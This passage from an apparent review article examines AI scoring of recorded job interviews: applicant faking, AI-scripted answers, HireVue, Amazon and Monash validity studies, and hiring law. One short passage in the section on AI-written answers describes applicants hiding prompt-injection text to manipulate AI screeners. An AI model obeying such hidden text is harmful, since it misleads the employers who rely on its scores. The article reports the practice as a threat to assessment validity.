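The freelancers were real applicants, but the researchers couldn't randomly assign them, so the other studies are better evidence of causation. The last study is the most realistic of those, because participants' rankings of four analytical and four intuitive attributes determined who got into the pool. Because they had to rank the attributes, participants couldn't claim all eight equally.

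The shift seems to come from a belief that AI rewards analytical qualities. On a seven-point scale, participants in the college study rated the AI's emphasis on these qualities at 5.79 and a human assessor's at 4.19. Goergen and colleagues then tried to change the belief. When people wrote down why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong, the shift disappeared. When another group wrote down why an algorithm could focus on emotions and intuition, they presented themselves as less analytical than people who expected a human assessor. This is good evidence that the belief causes the shift, so a news story about emotion-reading AI could change how applicants answer.

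Keeping a human in the process only partly solves the problem. Participants who learned that AI would handle the first stages and a person would make the final decision fell between the AI-only and human-only groups.

People adjust for human assessors too. In the study where people described themselves twice, a third group at the first stage described themselves without expecting to be assessed. They averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of analytical approach, compared with 5.60 for those expecting a human assessor and 5.85 for those expecting AI. If the unassessed descriptions are roughly honest, people shifted their answers more than twice as far for AI as for a human.

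Goergen and colleagues used the same study to simulate a hiring decision. If an employer required a score above 6, 27% of participants would pass only under AI assessment. That figure combines the effect of the assessor with ordinary inconsistency, because people answer the same questions somewhat differently a few days later. The published statistics imply a standard deviation of about 0.96 for scores at one stage and about 1.17 for the change in a person's score between the two assessors. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 20% of people would pass only under AI even if the assessor made no difference, and another 20% would pass only under a human.

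The overall pass rate is a better guide. The same people averaged 5.52 when they expected a human to assess them and 6.00 when they expected AI, so by the same rough calculation the pass rate would rise from about 31% to 50%. That is still a big enough change for an employer with a fixed cutoff to notice. Rankings could also shift, since the effect seems somewhat stronger among younger people.

These participants rated themselves or ranked attributes rather than recording an interview, and ratings and rankings are easier to adjust than a ninety-second story. In an interview, an applicant who organised a charity run would probably talk about the budget and the schedule, and leave out how they persuaded two volunteers to stop arguing. A scorer might then rate the same person higher on conscientiousness and lower on agreeableness. In exploratory analyses, participants who expected AI assessment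 also described themselves as less creative and less concerned with ethical and social considerations, so openness scores could fall too.

### Answers written by AI

In all of these experiments, people were supposed to compose their own answers. Applicants can now use apps that transcribe an interviewer's question and generate a reply for them to read aloud from a phone, a second monitor or a translucent overlay on the screen. Built In, a technology news site, describes an interviewer who noticed the generated text reflected in a candidate's glasses. United Nations University's *The New Arms Race* also lists coaching through an earpiece and deepfake avatars.

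This is easier in a recorded interview than in a live one. The applicant sees a fixed question, often has time to prepare (90 seconds in Lakhiwal and colleagues' main experiment), and usually faces no follow-up.

It is hard to say how many applicants read from AI-generated scripts. Braintrust, a recruiting company, cites a 2025 survey by the hiring-software firm Greenhouse in which 32% of hiring managers said they had caught applicants doing this. The share of applicants who use scripts could be much lower, because each manager may interview many people. If only 1% of applicants used scripts and managers always caught them, a manager who had interviewed 40 people would have a one-in-three chance of having caught at least one. But managers surely miss many cases. In the same survey, 22% said they had caught prompt injections, hidden text that tries to manipulate the AI reading an application.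 An applicant typing answers for a language-model scorer could try the same trick.

The effect on a transcript score could be large. Suppose that scores correlate .40 with the trait among applicants who answer for themselves, and that 30% of applicants read out generated answers whose scores are unrelated to the trait. If generated answers get the same average score and vary as much as the others, the correlation across all applicants falls to .28. If they average one standard deviation higher, it falls to about .25, and the 30% who used AI take about 70% of the places on a shortlist of the top 10%. These numbers are invented, but it is plausible that scorers that respond to good writing would give generated answers higher scores.

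How much an interview reveals about personality depends on how the applicant uses the tool. Someone who practises with a chatbot the night before may still describe things they really did, and their answers can still be evidence of how they work. If the app supplies the story, the transcript contains almost no evidence of the applicant's personality. A scorer that also uses sound and video still has the applicant's own voice and face, but it is scoring someone reading aloud, as in the test where a journalist read out a German encyclopedia entry. Facts that an employer can check elsewhere, such as whether the charity run took place, are still useful.

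### Is self-presentation a skill worth measuring?

Applicants can fake questionnaires too, and ticking "strongly agree" is easier than inventing a convincing story. Virginia Tech's *AI algorithms can add objectivity in assessing job applicants* presents automated interviews as a possible alternative to self-reports partly for this reason.

AI has made questionnaires even easier to fake. Phillips and Robie tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Google Bard and Jasper on two personality questionnaires in *Can a computer outfake a human?*. Most of the models did at least as well as people at faking the easier questionnaire, but had more trouble with the harder one. Today's models are much more capable, so the harder format probably offers less protection now. A later paper by Robie, Phillips and colleagues (2025), *Can ChatGPT outperform humans in faking a personality assessment while avoiding detection?*,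 suggests that traditional detection methods may not catch answers faked with AI. An employer who drops interview scores because applicants can game them therefore shouldn't replace them with an unsupervised online questionnaire.

The more interesting reply is that faking well takes ability, because an applicant has to work out what each question is meant to measure. *The Good, the Bad, and the Clever* explains that researchers call this the ability to identify criteria, and measure it by asking interviewees afterwards what they think each question assessed. Someone who realises that a question about a conflict with a coworker is meant to measure agreeableness might also be good at working out what a customer wants.

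Geiger, Olderbak and colleagues (2018), in *The “g” in Faking*, cite a meta-analytic finding that faking does not affect the criterion validity of personality questionnaires used in selection. They take this as a sign that people need cognitive ability to fake towards the ideal profile for a job. If so, faking would replace some of the trait information in the score with information about ability, which also helps people do their jobs. That could preserve criterion validity while reducing construct validity.

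The evidence that cleverer people fake more effectively in interviews is weak. Buehl and Melchers (2017), in *Individual Difference Variables and the Occurrence and Effectiveness of Faking Behavior*, surveyed 222 people and ran an interview simulation with 108 more. Personality and attitudes towards faking influenced who faked, but they found no evidence for the moderating effect of cognitive ability they had expected. A sample of 108 could easily miss a modest effect. Still, if willingness matters more than ability, faking mainly benefits people who don't mind doing it, and few employers want to select for that.

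The reply therefore works best for honest self-presentation in jobs that require it. A salesperson who picks the most relevant true story and tells it well has shown a useful skill, which an employer could reasonably score as communication or persuasion, though not as conscientiousness. The reply doesn't cover an applicant who reads out a generated answer, who has shown only that they can read aloud convincingly.

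## Outcome studies: whether the scores predict job performance

An employer may not care whether a score reflects conscientiousness or skill at presenting oneself, as long as people with high scores do the job better. Checking this requires records of job performance. These are hard to get, so there is much less evidence on outcomes than on agreement with raters. Stevenor and colleagues, for example, had supervisors' ratings for only 25 people.

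### Five employers and a correlation of .24

The most direct evidence comes from HireVue. Liff, Mondragon and colleagues (2024), in *Psychometric Properties of Automated Video Interview Competency Assessments*, tested models that score fifteen competencies, such as adaptability and dependability, from transcripts alone. Four of the five authors worked for HireVue, which sells the assessments, and the fifth was at Utah State University.

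The models learned from real applicants' answers, which is an advantage over most research. Thirty trained evaluators rated the answers on five-point scales with behavioural examples, and at least two rated each answer. On answers left out of training, the software's scores correlated .66 with the averaged ratings, compared with .37 for Hickman and colleagues' personality models on new samples. The averaged ratings had a reliability of .66, so the correlation could not have been much higher than √.66, or .81.

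The models separated the competencies less well. Scores for different competencies correlated .58 on average, and the communication score correlated .74 with the others. The composure score correlated .83 with the communication score but only .68 with evaluators' ratings of composure. Some of this overlap is inevitable because the software scores communication from the same answers, but a composure score that correlates so strongly with communication may be a poor measure of how calm someone is.

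Score differences between demographic groups were small, at most 0.14 standard deviations in the training sample. HireVue had kept them small by adding a penalty for group differences to the training formula, which slightly reduced agreement with the evaluators. The researchers had no self-reported demographic data for most applicants, so they used software to guess race, gender and age from video thumbnails. The software had classified race correctly 87% of the time in an earlier study. Wrong guesses mix the groups together, which tends to make gaps look smaller than they are.

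Liff and colleagues then compared scores with performance at five American organisations:

| Job | Competencies scored | Measure of performance | People | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health-insurance sales by phone | Drive for results | Revenue relative to marketing cost | 228 | .27 |
| Retail call centre | Adaptability, communication, composure, dependability, service | Mix of supervisor evaluations, adherence to standards and customer surveys | 165 | .23 |
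| Insurance call centre | Communication, composure, dependability, problem solving, teamwork | Customer satisfaction survey | 259 | .26 |
| Factory maintenance | Safety and compliance | One-question supervisor rating | 292 | .20 |
| Insurance call centre | Composure, problem solving | One-question supervisor rating | 180 | .23 |

The average correlation, weighted by sample size, was .24. Based on 1,124 people in total, the true average for workplaces like these is probably between about .18 and .29. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, about 58% of people in the top half on the score will also be in the top half on performance, compared with 50% by chance. This gain is modest but useful to an employer who can cheaply score thousands of applicants.

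Liff and colleagues conclude that the scores predict performance across a wide variety of jobs and industries. That conclusion is too strong, because four of the five groups worked in call centres, where the job is mostly talking. The maintenance workers were the only group whose work didn't consist mainly of speaking well. Their correlation was the lowest, but the samples are too small to distinguish .20 from .27.

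HireVue also has a commercial interest in the result and could choose which clients' data to publish. The five correlations don't suggest that it picked only favorable data, but an independent replication would be stronger evidence than another study by the company.

### Corrected and uncorrected correlations

A 2022 meta-analysis by Sackett and colleagues found an average uncorrected correlation of .32 between human ratings of structured interviews and job performance. That average came from 105 results, so it is much better established than HireVue's .24. At .32, about 60% of people in the top half on the interview would also be in the top half on performance. On this evidence, the software predicts job performance slightly less well than human interviewers do.

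Researchers often correct such correlations for two problems. The first is that performance ratings are unreliable, so researchers divide the correlation by the square root of the ratings' reliability. The second is range restriction. Employers rarely hire the lowest scorers, so nobody knows how they would have performed, and the people who remain differ less from one another than applicants do. If u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by that among the people hired, and the employer hired on the score itself, the estimate for all applicants is

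r × u / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

For example, if scores vary 1.3 times as much among applicants as among hires, .24 becomes .31.

Liff and colleagues made no corrections because they had little information about how each employer had used the scores, so their figure of .24 is probably conservative. A fair comparison applies any correction to both the software's figure and the interviewers' uncorrected .32. A common estimate of the reliability of supervisors' ratings is .52, and dividing both figures by √.52 raises the software's to .33 and the interviewers' to about .44. Correcting only the software's figure would make it look as good as the interviewers'.

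Nobody collected separate human ratings of the interviews at the five organisations, so it is unclear whether trained people would have predicted job performance better than the software did from the same recordings.

### Amazon's audio simulation

Amazon compared scores from a similar kind of test with job performance. In *Developing and Validating Automated Scoring for an Audio Constructed Response Simulation*, Liu, McNeney and colleagues, who all worked for Amazon, asked recently hired professional staff to respond aloud to five workplace scenarios. Of the 3,174 employees who took part, only 290 were included in the correlations with job performance, because the researchers needed the other responses to train the model or lacked enough ratings for them.

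Up to six psychologists rated each person on seven skills, including active listening and decision making. The language model BERT then learned to predict their average ratings from transcripts. In the final test, the model's scores correlated .66 to .74 with the psychologists' ratings.

| Score | Correlation with managers' ratings of overall performance | After corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Software, average of seven skills | .12 | .23 |
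| Psychologists, average of seven skills | .13 | .25 |
| Software, oral communication | .17 | .25 |
| Software, decision making | .10 | .21 |
| Number of words spoken | −.01 | .01 |

The software predicted performance about as well as the psychologists who had trained it, which supports using it in their place, but neither predicted it strongly. With 290 people, the uncorrected correlation of .12 is compatible with a true value anywhere from almost zero to about .23. The corrections nearly double it, partly because these employees had already passed Amazon's other tests and interviews. The adjustment is reasonable, but the larger figure depends on assumptions about people Amazon never hired.

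Oral communication was the best single predictor, although the differences between skills are well within the margin of error. Word count did not predict job performance, even though longer answers raised nearly every trait score in Stevenor and colleagues' study of real applicants. If the same holds elsewhere, scoring longer answers higher helps models match raters but doesn't help employers find better workers.

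### Personality scores and outcomes

Both companies scored competencies or skills. The evidence that personality scores predict job performance is much weaker. In *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews*, Sylvara, Wang and colleagues had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults. They scored the Big Five from the typed answers, once with a language model and once with a trained model, and tested whether either set of scores predicted outcomes better than a personality questionnaire alone.

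Neither set of scores improved the prediction of job performance. Some scores did improve the prediction of organisational citizenship behaviour, meaning voluntary help such as showing a new colleague around. Agreeableness scores from the language model explained an extra 4% of the variance in this behaviour among students and 8% among working adults. The researchers ran many tests, so chance would have produced a few positive results, but agreeableness is a sensible predictor of helping, and the result appeared in both samples.

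The participants rated their own performance, with items such as "I am very competent at what I do." A self-report questionnaire has an advantage in predicting another self-report, since people who think well of themselves will score high on both. This made the test harder for the interview scores, so it doesn't show that they would fail to predict a supervisor's opinion.

### Following applicants for a year

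The most favourable recent result comes from *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026), a field experiment led by researchers at Monash University. They advertised real jobs for programmers, web designers and content creators in the United States and received 3,296 applications. They randomly assigned most applicants to a recorded interview, but only 40% of these completed it, compared with 68% of those invited to a live online interview. The scores therefore cover only a self-selected minority of the applicants assigned to the recorded interview.

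A commercial AI tool and four professional recruiters then scored the same 1,019 interviews. The paper doesn't name the tool, but it describes a RoBERTa model combined with word counts and trained on evaluators' ratings from "novice" to "expert". This closely matches HireVue's published method, and Josh Liff appears in the acknowledgements, so the tool is probably HireVue's. If so, the study is a useful outside test of the same kind of model, but it adds no evidence about other vendors' tools.

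About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants on LinkedIn and found roughly 80% of them. The table shows how many percentage points the chance of each outcome rose when a score was one standard deviation higher.

| Outcome on LinkedIn | AI tool's score | Recruiter's score |
|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 |
| In work, among those unemployed when they applied | 7.9 | 1.2 |
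| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 |

Avery and colleagues say that the tool predicted success substantially better than the recruiters did. The pattern is consistent, but the difference is less certain than they suggest. It is statistically significant only at the 10% level for the first two outcomes, which the researchers had registered in advance. It is clearest for seniority, which they added later. Seniority is also the weakest test of the tool, because someone with a senior title this year probably had a fairly senior one last year and may simply have sounded experienced in the interview. After controls for experience, education and similar characteristics, the link between the tool's scores and seniority was also significant only at the 10% level.

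The tool's score explained 2% of the variance in who found a new job or role, a correlation of about .14. The correlation for recruiters' scores was about .08. Usually only one recruiter scored each interview, which adds noise, but correcting for the recruiters' reliability of .66 raises their correlation only to about .10. Software that scored applicants' CVs predicted this outcome nearly as well as the interview tool. Among people who completed the interview, those with a CV score one standard deviation higher were 5.4 percentage points more likely to find a new job.

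The recruiters may have done worse partly because they formed a single impression of each applicant. Their ratings of the first answer correlated above .80 with their ratings of each later answer, compared with .49 to .56 for the tool. As a result, adding the later ratings barely improved the recruiters' predictions, while the tool's predictions improved with each question. Avery and colleagues attribute the recruiters' high correlations to anchoring on the first answer, but a general liking for the applicant would produce the same pattern.

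The tool also scored women 0.25 standard deviations higher than men, while the recruiters scored them 0.11 lower. It scored applicants from underrepresented minorities, mostly Black and Hispanic, 0.19 higher than the other applicants, while the recruiters scored them 0.14 lower. These gaps change who gets shortlisted. Men made up 63% of the recruiters' top 10% and 42% of the tool's, while underrepresented minorities made up 30% of the recruiters' and 42% of the tool's. The results are evidence against the assumption that software must disadvantage these groups more than people do. But nobody knows how strong the applicants really were on the competencies, so the gaps don't show whose scores were more accurate.

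### Being hired is a different outcome from doing the job well

The Monash outcomes don't include job performance. Applicants normally have to pass another employer's interview to get a new job, so a score that measured only interview skill would predict who gets one, even if that skill were useless on the job. Avery and colleagues reason that better workers are more likely to find jobs. This is surely true to some extent, but their data can't separate being a better worker from being better at getting hired.

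The outcome also counts some good workers as failures. An employed programmer whose firm offers a large raise may stay there, and on LinkedIn this looks the same as a year of rejections. The measure for unemployed applicants avoids this problem but covers only about 300 people. Outdated profiles don't seem to explain the findings, since the results for new jobs were similar among people who had recently been active on LinkedIn.

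Performance records from the applicants' new employers would settle whether the scores predict job performance, but they would be very hard to collect. How long people stayed in their new jobs would be a useful substitute, because employers tend to dismiss people who interviewed well but can't do the work.

### Trials in which AI asks the questions

Two large randomised trials often cited as evidence for AI interviews do not test whether the scores predict job performance. The first, Jabarian and Henkel's *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), compared interviews led by an AI voice agent with those led by human recruiters. It covered 48 postings for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines (ERE, *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study*, 2025). The firm randomised 67,056 eligible applications (*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a 2026 review of the field).

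In every condition, human recruiters evaluated the interviews and decided whom to hire, using the interview and a standardised test. The trial therefore tests whether an AI interviewer draws out better material for people to judge, not whether an automated interview score is valid. The AI interviewer does seem to help, as the 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* reports that the AI-led interviews were more structured and consistent, and that this was associated with more information relevant to hiring.

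Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025) quotes the main results, which show that across all applicants, the AI interviewer led to 12% more offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more people still employed after 30 days. The last increase mostly reflects the larger number of people who started, since the share of starters who stayed was about the same (1.17/1.18 = .99). The firm had performance records for only some of the people hired, and these showed no significant differences. Hiring more people without a fall in quality is a good result for an employer with vacancies to fill.

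The second trial does include a score. In *Better Together*, Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 36,862 applicants for a junior developer job to either CV screening or an interview conducted and assessed by AI. Two of the four authors were affiliated with micro1, the company that makes the system. Recruiters picked finalists from each group, and a human interviewer who didn't know which group they came from decided who passed. Among the finalists, 54% of the AI group passed, compared with 34% of the CV group.

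Each group had only 35 finalists, so these percentages represent 19 and 12 people. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 12 points, so the true effect could be anything from a small disadvantage to a gain of over 40 points. The outcome is also another interview, and a first interview could easily predict success in a second because the same people are good at both.

The AI interview also filtered applicants before scoring them, because only 24% of those invited completed it. Aka and colleagues checked LinkedIn five months later and found that people who completed the interview were more likely to have a new job than people who didn't. But among those who completed it, those who passed were only slightly more likely to have one than those who failed, and the difference was not statistically significant. So much of the apparent benefit may come from selecting people willing to spend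 40 minutes on an application, which an employer could do with a long task that isn't scored.

### Prediction without measurement

Even a score that predicts supervisors' ratings may not measure what its name says. In the earlier fluency example, a "conscientiousness" score correlated .89 with fluency and .45 with the trait. Suppose now that performance ratings correlate .27 with fluency and not at all with conscientiousness. The score then predicts performance at

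.89 × .27 = .24

This correlation is the same as HireVue's average, although conscientiousness contributes nothing to the prediction. An employer who judged tests only by how well they predict job performance would keep this score and reject a perfect measure of conscientiousness.

The example shows only that a correlation of .24 is compatible with this explanation. HireVue's models score competencies, not conscientiousness, and the scores could predict performance because they measure those competencies, verbal ability, or both. HireVue could test this by checking whether the other scores still predict performance among people with equal communication scores. It already has the data, because two of the five organisations used the communication score alongside others. If the other scores no longer predicted performance, an employer would have little reason to pay for separate scores for composure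 and dependability.

The outcome measure, like the score, can be flawed. Psychologists call it contaminated when something other than performance affects it. If supervisors like fluent people more, their ratings might still correlate .27 with fluency even if fluent people do no better work. An employer who hired the top 10% on the score would then see average ratings rise by about 0.4 standard deviations while the quality of work stayed the same.

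When interview raters and supervisors share a preference, it raises the correlation between interview scores and performance ratings, and the usual correction for unreliability raises it further. The correction divides the correlation by the square root of the reliability, which assumes that errors in the ratings are random and therefore lower the correlation.

Contamination by supervisors can't explain all of HireVue's results, since the highest correlation was with sales revenue. An insurance seller who speaks fluently may really sell more. If so, fluency belongs in the prediction, but it shouldn't be labeled "drive for results". Customer surveys are more ambiguous, because a customer who dislikes an agent's accent may give a low rating after good service.

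### Personality from a photograph

Guenzel and colleagues (2025) used AI to infer the Big Five from photographs of business-school graduates' faces, and found that the inferred traits predicted career outcomes such as pay. The photographs show face shape, grooming, expression and the choice of picture, some of which might reflect personality, but they don't show behaviour at work. This makes the result harder to interpret.

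Software could predict pay from faces even if its personality labels were wrong. If employers and clients treat people with a certain look as competent, those people will earn more, and software that detects the look will predict their pay. An employer who hired on this basis would repeat other people's favouritism, and the later careers of those hired would seem to confirm the software's scores.

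Most people would object to hiring from photographs, even if the correlation with job performance were high enough to satisfy someone who cared only about prediction. They would have to argue either that the performance measure is contaminated or that some predictors are unfair to use even when they work. Both objections also apply to interview scores, though less strongly, because an answer to a question about work at least contains relevant behaviour.

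### Is prediction enough?

The case for relying on prediction is stronger than critics usually acknowledge. An employer has to choose someone, and human interviewers can't fully explain their judgements either. If software identifies better workers at lower cost, refusing to use it until psychologists agree on what it measures would mean hiring weaker workers. Liff and colleagues mention the view that explanation is unnecessary and that models should be judged by their usefulness over time. Hogan and Blickle's claim that scores mean what they predict supports the same approach.

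Neither company goes that far. Liff and colleagues want to know whether the words that matter most to a model fit the competency it is meant to score, because developers could learn from a mismatch what to fix. Liu and colleagues trained their model on ratings of named skills, arguing that this makes the score easier to explain, connect to the job and defend legally. They deliberately avoided training it to predict job performance directly, which they call a "black box" approach. But naming a skill explains a score only if the score measures that skill, and the scores for most of Amazon's skills overlapped heavily with one another, whether people or the model assigned them.

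Unexplained predictors could be discriminatory. The standard check is whether people from different groups who have equal scores go on to perform equally well. Liu and colleagues found no significant differences, but they calculated that their test had only a 14% chance of detecting a small effect for Black employees. The check also relies on managers' ratings being accurate. If managers underrate a group and the software scores that group too low for the same reason, the scores will match the ratings and the check won't detect the bias.

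The other worry is that a score may not predict performance in a new job. A score that predicts call-centre performance because it measures fluency will probably be a poor predictor for warehouse staff, while one that measures dependability might work for both. Few employers hire enough people to test the score again in each new job, as supporters of pure prediction might recommend. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of .24, an employer needs performance records for about 130 people in the same job. Employers with fewer have to rely on results from other workplaces, and they need some idea of what the score measures to judge whether those results will apply to their own staff.

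## Documents, laws and professional standards: what must be shown before use

Professional standards describe the evidence an employer should have before using an interview score. The law usually requires much less, and in many places an employer can use a score without showing that it measures anything.

### The professional texts

Under the 2014 *Standards*, test makers who use an algorithm to score complex answers should document what answers at each score level look like, and explain the theory and data behind the algorithm in enough detail to connect the scores to the construct. For the charity-run answer, a vendor would have to describe how an answer that scores 80 for conscientiousness differs from one that scores 50, and why that difference reflects conscientiousness, which a list of cue weights alone would not explain.

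The *Standards* also expect evidence for each score that a test reports. A vendor that reports five traits therefore needs five sets of evidence.

The 2018 edition of SIOP's *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures* applies the same idea of validity to hiring. Validation starts with an analysis of the work, and employers may rely on studies from other workplaces if the jobs are similar enough. In a statement on AI, SIOP (2024) confirmed that the *Principles* cover all selection procedures, including those that use machine learning. SIOP's 2023 guidance on AI-based assessments also holds new technology to the same standard. Under that guidance, scores should relate clearly to the job, predict performance, be fair and stay consistent when someone is assessed again, and developers should document each step.

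Neither text sets a minimum correlation, and nobody enforces them. A vendor can say that it follows both and publish very little.

### The Uniform Guidelines and their three routes

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978, turned similar ideas into regulation. If a procedure has an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group, the employer must validate it in one of three ways.

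| Route | What the employer must show | Essential items to document | Available for a "conscientiousness" score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion-related | Scores predict, or correlate significantly with, important elements of work behaviour | 34 | Yes |
| Content | The procedure is a representative sample of important aspects of the job | 19 | No |
| Construct | The procedure measures characteristics that matter for success in the job | 25 | Yes, but it needs criterion evidence too |

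(The counts of essential items come from the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a Justice Department opinion that attacks the Guidelines.)

Under the Guidelines, content evidence alone can't support a procedure that claims to measure a trait such as personality, judgement or leadership. Renaming the score "dependability" probably wouldn't change that. A ninety-second story about keeping a commitment is a sample of storytelling, whereas a simulated sales call might count as a sample of sales work.

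The Guidelines also reject promotional literature and "assumptions of validity based on a procedure's name or descriptive labels" as proof. The warning about names may be the most useful for interview scores, since a score's name is often the main thing a recruiter knows about it.

In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), a paper mill defended two ability tests with a study comparing test scores to supervisors' rankings of their staff. The Supreme Court found the study inadequate, partly because the supervisors had been told only to pick the better worker, so nobody could tell what they were judging. The same objection might apply to two of HireVue's five performance correlations, which rely on one-question supervisor ratings.

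The big gap in the Guidelines is that they require validation only after a selection procedure has an adverse impact. Software that assigned conscientiousness scores at random would pass about the same share of every group, so its buyer would never have to show that the scores meant anything.

### The federal opinion of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice to the US executive branch, told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) that the validation requirement is unlawful and unconstitutional. It argued mainly that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers to make decisions based on race. On its reading of Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. Under this reading, selection procedures are presumed to be job-related, and anyone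 who sues must prove that the practice itself caused the gap in outcomes and that an equally effective alternative would cause a smaller gap.

If courts accepted this, an employer could defend a conscientiousness score by saying that it is rational to want organised salespeople. Courts might hardly consider whether the software can identify them, because the opinion would condemn only arbitrary practices with "no plausible job-relatedness".

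Some of the opinion's practical complaints are fair. A small employer can't easily produce 34 items of documentation, and it often won't know that a procedure has an adverse impact until it has paid for a study. But these complaints support simplifying the validation rules more than they support presuming that a test works. Since Congress amended it in 1991, the statute has still required the employer to demonstrate that a challenged practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity".

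Crowell's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still be liable for disparate impact, because the opinion lacks the force of law. But the EEOC had already decided to stop investigations based on disparate impact, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, although the firm says the opinion is "not an obituary" for the doctrine. Pressure to produce validity evidence will now come mostly from private lawsuits and the states.

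The Guidelines are being withdrawn, but they lasted at least into the autumn. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets the rules for federal hiring, cited the opinion when it removed references to them from its own regulations, effective 31 July. NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations* notes that federal agencies must still use job-related, professionally developed procedures. The EEOC's regulatory agenda lists a final rule to rescind the Guidelines, as Constangy's *The Big Ten* reports. An agenda is only a statement of intent, but by late October the EEOC had sent the proposed rescission to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Yet two weeks after the opinion, federal officials had renewed the Guidelines' record-keeping requirements until June 2029, as DirectEmployers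 (2026) reported.

The opinion covers Title VII but not disability law. The Americans with Disabilities Act contains something close to a construct validity requirement. When an applicant has a disability that impairs sensory, manual or speaking skills, the employer must choose and give tests so that the results reflect what the test "purports to measure" and not the impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. If software gives a deaf applicant a low teamwork score because it misheard her, this provision applies much more directly than any rule about selection rates. It protects only people with disabilities, so an applicant with a regional accent couldn't use it.

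### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has banned most emotion recognition at work since 2 February 2025, the date given in *Prohibited practices* by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The ban applies to both employers and vendors and covers employment from recruitment to dismissal, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. There are exceptions for medical and safety uses.

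The EU's ban on emotion inference applies to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. According to CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, the European Commission's guidelines put emotion inferred from written text outside the ban. The ban therefore stops an employer from using software to infer nervousness from an applicant's voice, but not from using a language model to infer it from the transcript.

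Whether the ban covers personality scores is less clear. Extraversion is a trait, not an emotion, so a model that goes straight from loudness and smile movements to an extraversion score may fall outside the ban, while one that first labels the applicant "happy" falls inside it. The guidelines aren't binding, and courts may draw the line elsewhere. The ban has little to do with accuracy, since it would cover software that read emotions perfectly but not a worthless trait score from text.

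Other interview scoring comes under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The European Commission treats systems that evaluate job candidates as high-risk, and one of its examples is a camera system that tests the eyesight of would-be pilots. Under draft guidelines described in DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, a system may still be high-risk when a recruiter makes the final decision, if the system's output heavily influences who advances.

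These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, citing delays in preparing technical standards. They will now apply to employment systems from 2 December 2027 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* lists risk management, data governance, technical documentation, human oversight and accuracy among the duties. None of them mentions construct validity by name, but the article on data governance requires developers to set out their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent", which is almost what Jacobs and Wallach asked for. A developer that trains on observer ratings would have to write down that it treats those ratings as measures of conscientiousness, and a regulator could then ask why.

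The accuracy duty could be weaker than it sounds, because a vendor might declare its scores' agreement with trained raters as accuracy.

### New York City, Illinois and California

American state and city rules on automated hiring mostly concern notice and discrimination.

| Rule | Main requirements | Is evidence of validity required? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023 | Independent bias audit within the past year; published summary; notice to candidates | No |
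| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, in force since 2020 | Notice, an explanation of how the AI works and what characteristics it evaluates, consent, deletion on request | No |
| Illinois Human Rights Act, as amended from January 2026 | Notice; no use of AI that has the effect of discriminating | Not directly |
| California civil rights regulations on automated decisions, in force since October 2025 | No discriminatory systems; records kept for four years | Only after an adverse impact, when the employer must show that the system is job-related |
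| California privacy regulations on automated decisions, with duties for employers from January 2027 | Notice, access to information, and in some cases a right to opt out | Partly |

The last entry is "partly" because an employer can refuse to let applicants opt out of a hiring tool if it uses the tool only to assess their ability to do the job, and the tool works for that purpose without unlawful discrimination. It is uncertain how much proof employers will need that a tool "works." California's employment regulations have long adopted the Uniform Guidelines by reference, so the 1978 rules may still apply there after their federal repeal.

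The Illinois interview law requires employers to tell applicants which characteristics the software evaluates, but an employer can comply by naming conscientiousness whether or not the software measures it.

New York's audit requirement is the most quantitative of these rules. For software that produces scores, the auditor finds the share of each sex and racial group that scores above the median and divides it by the share in the highest-scoring group. The law sets no minimum for this ratio.

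Comparing how many people in each group score above the median can understate the gap in pass rates at a stricter cutoff. Suppose two equally large groups differ by 0.2 standard deviations and scores follow a bell curve. About 54% of one group and 46% of the other will be above the median, a ratio of .85. If the employer sets a cutoff that passes 10% of the higher-scoring group, only about 7% of the other group will pass, and the ratio falls to .69. The published audit would meet the four-fifths rule even though the employer's actual shortlist would not.

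### What vendors publish

In *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (2020), Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues examined the public claims of 18 vendors of algorithmic hiring assessments and found little detail about how the vendors validated their products. Unsurprisingly, given the legal incentives, vendors said more about bias, which they often addressed by adjusting models to meet the four-fifths rule.

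In HireVue's 2021 technical paper, Leutner and colleagues report that interview scores correlated .55 to .74 with trained evaluators' ratings of the same competency. Their Big Five scores, which correlated .52 to .72 with personality questionnaires, came from games, so the paper has no figures for personality scored from interviews. An employer could easily miss this if a brochure mentioned both "conscientiousness" and "video interview".

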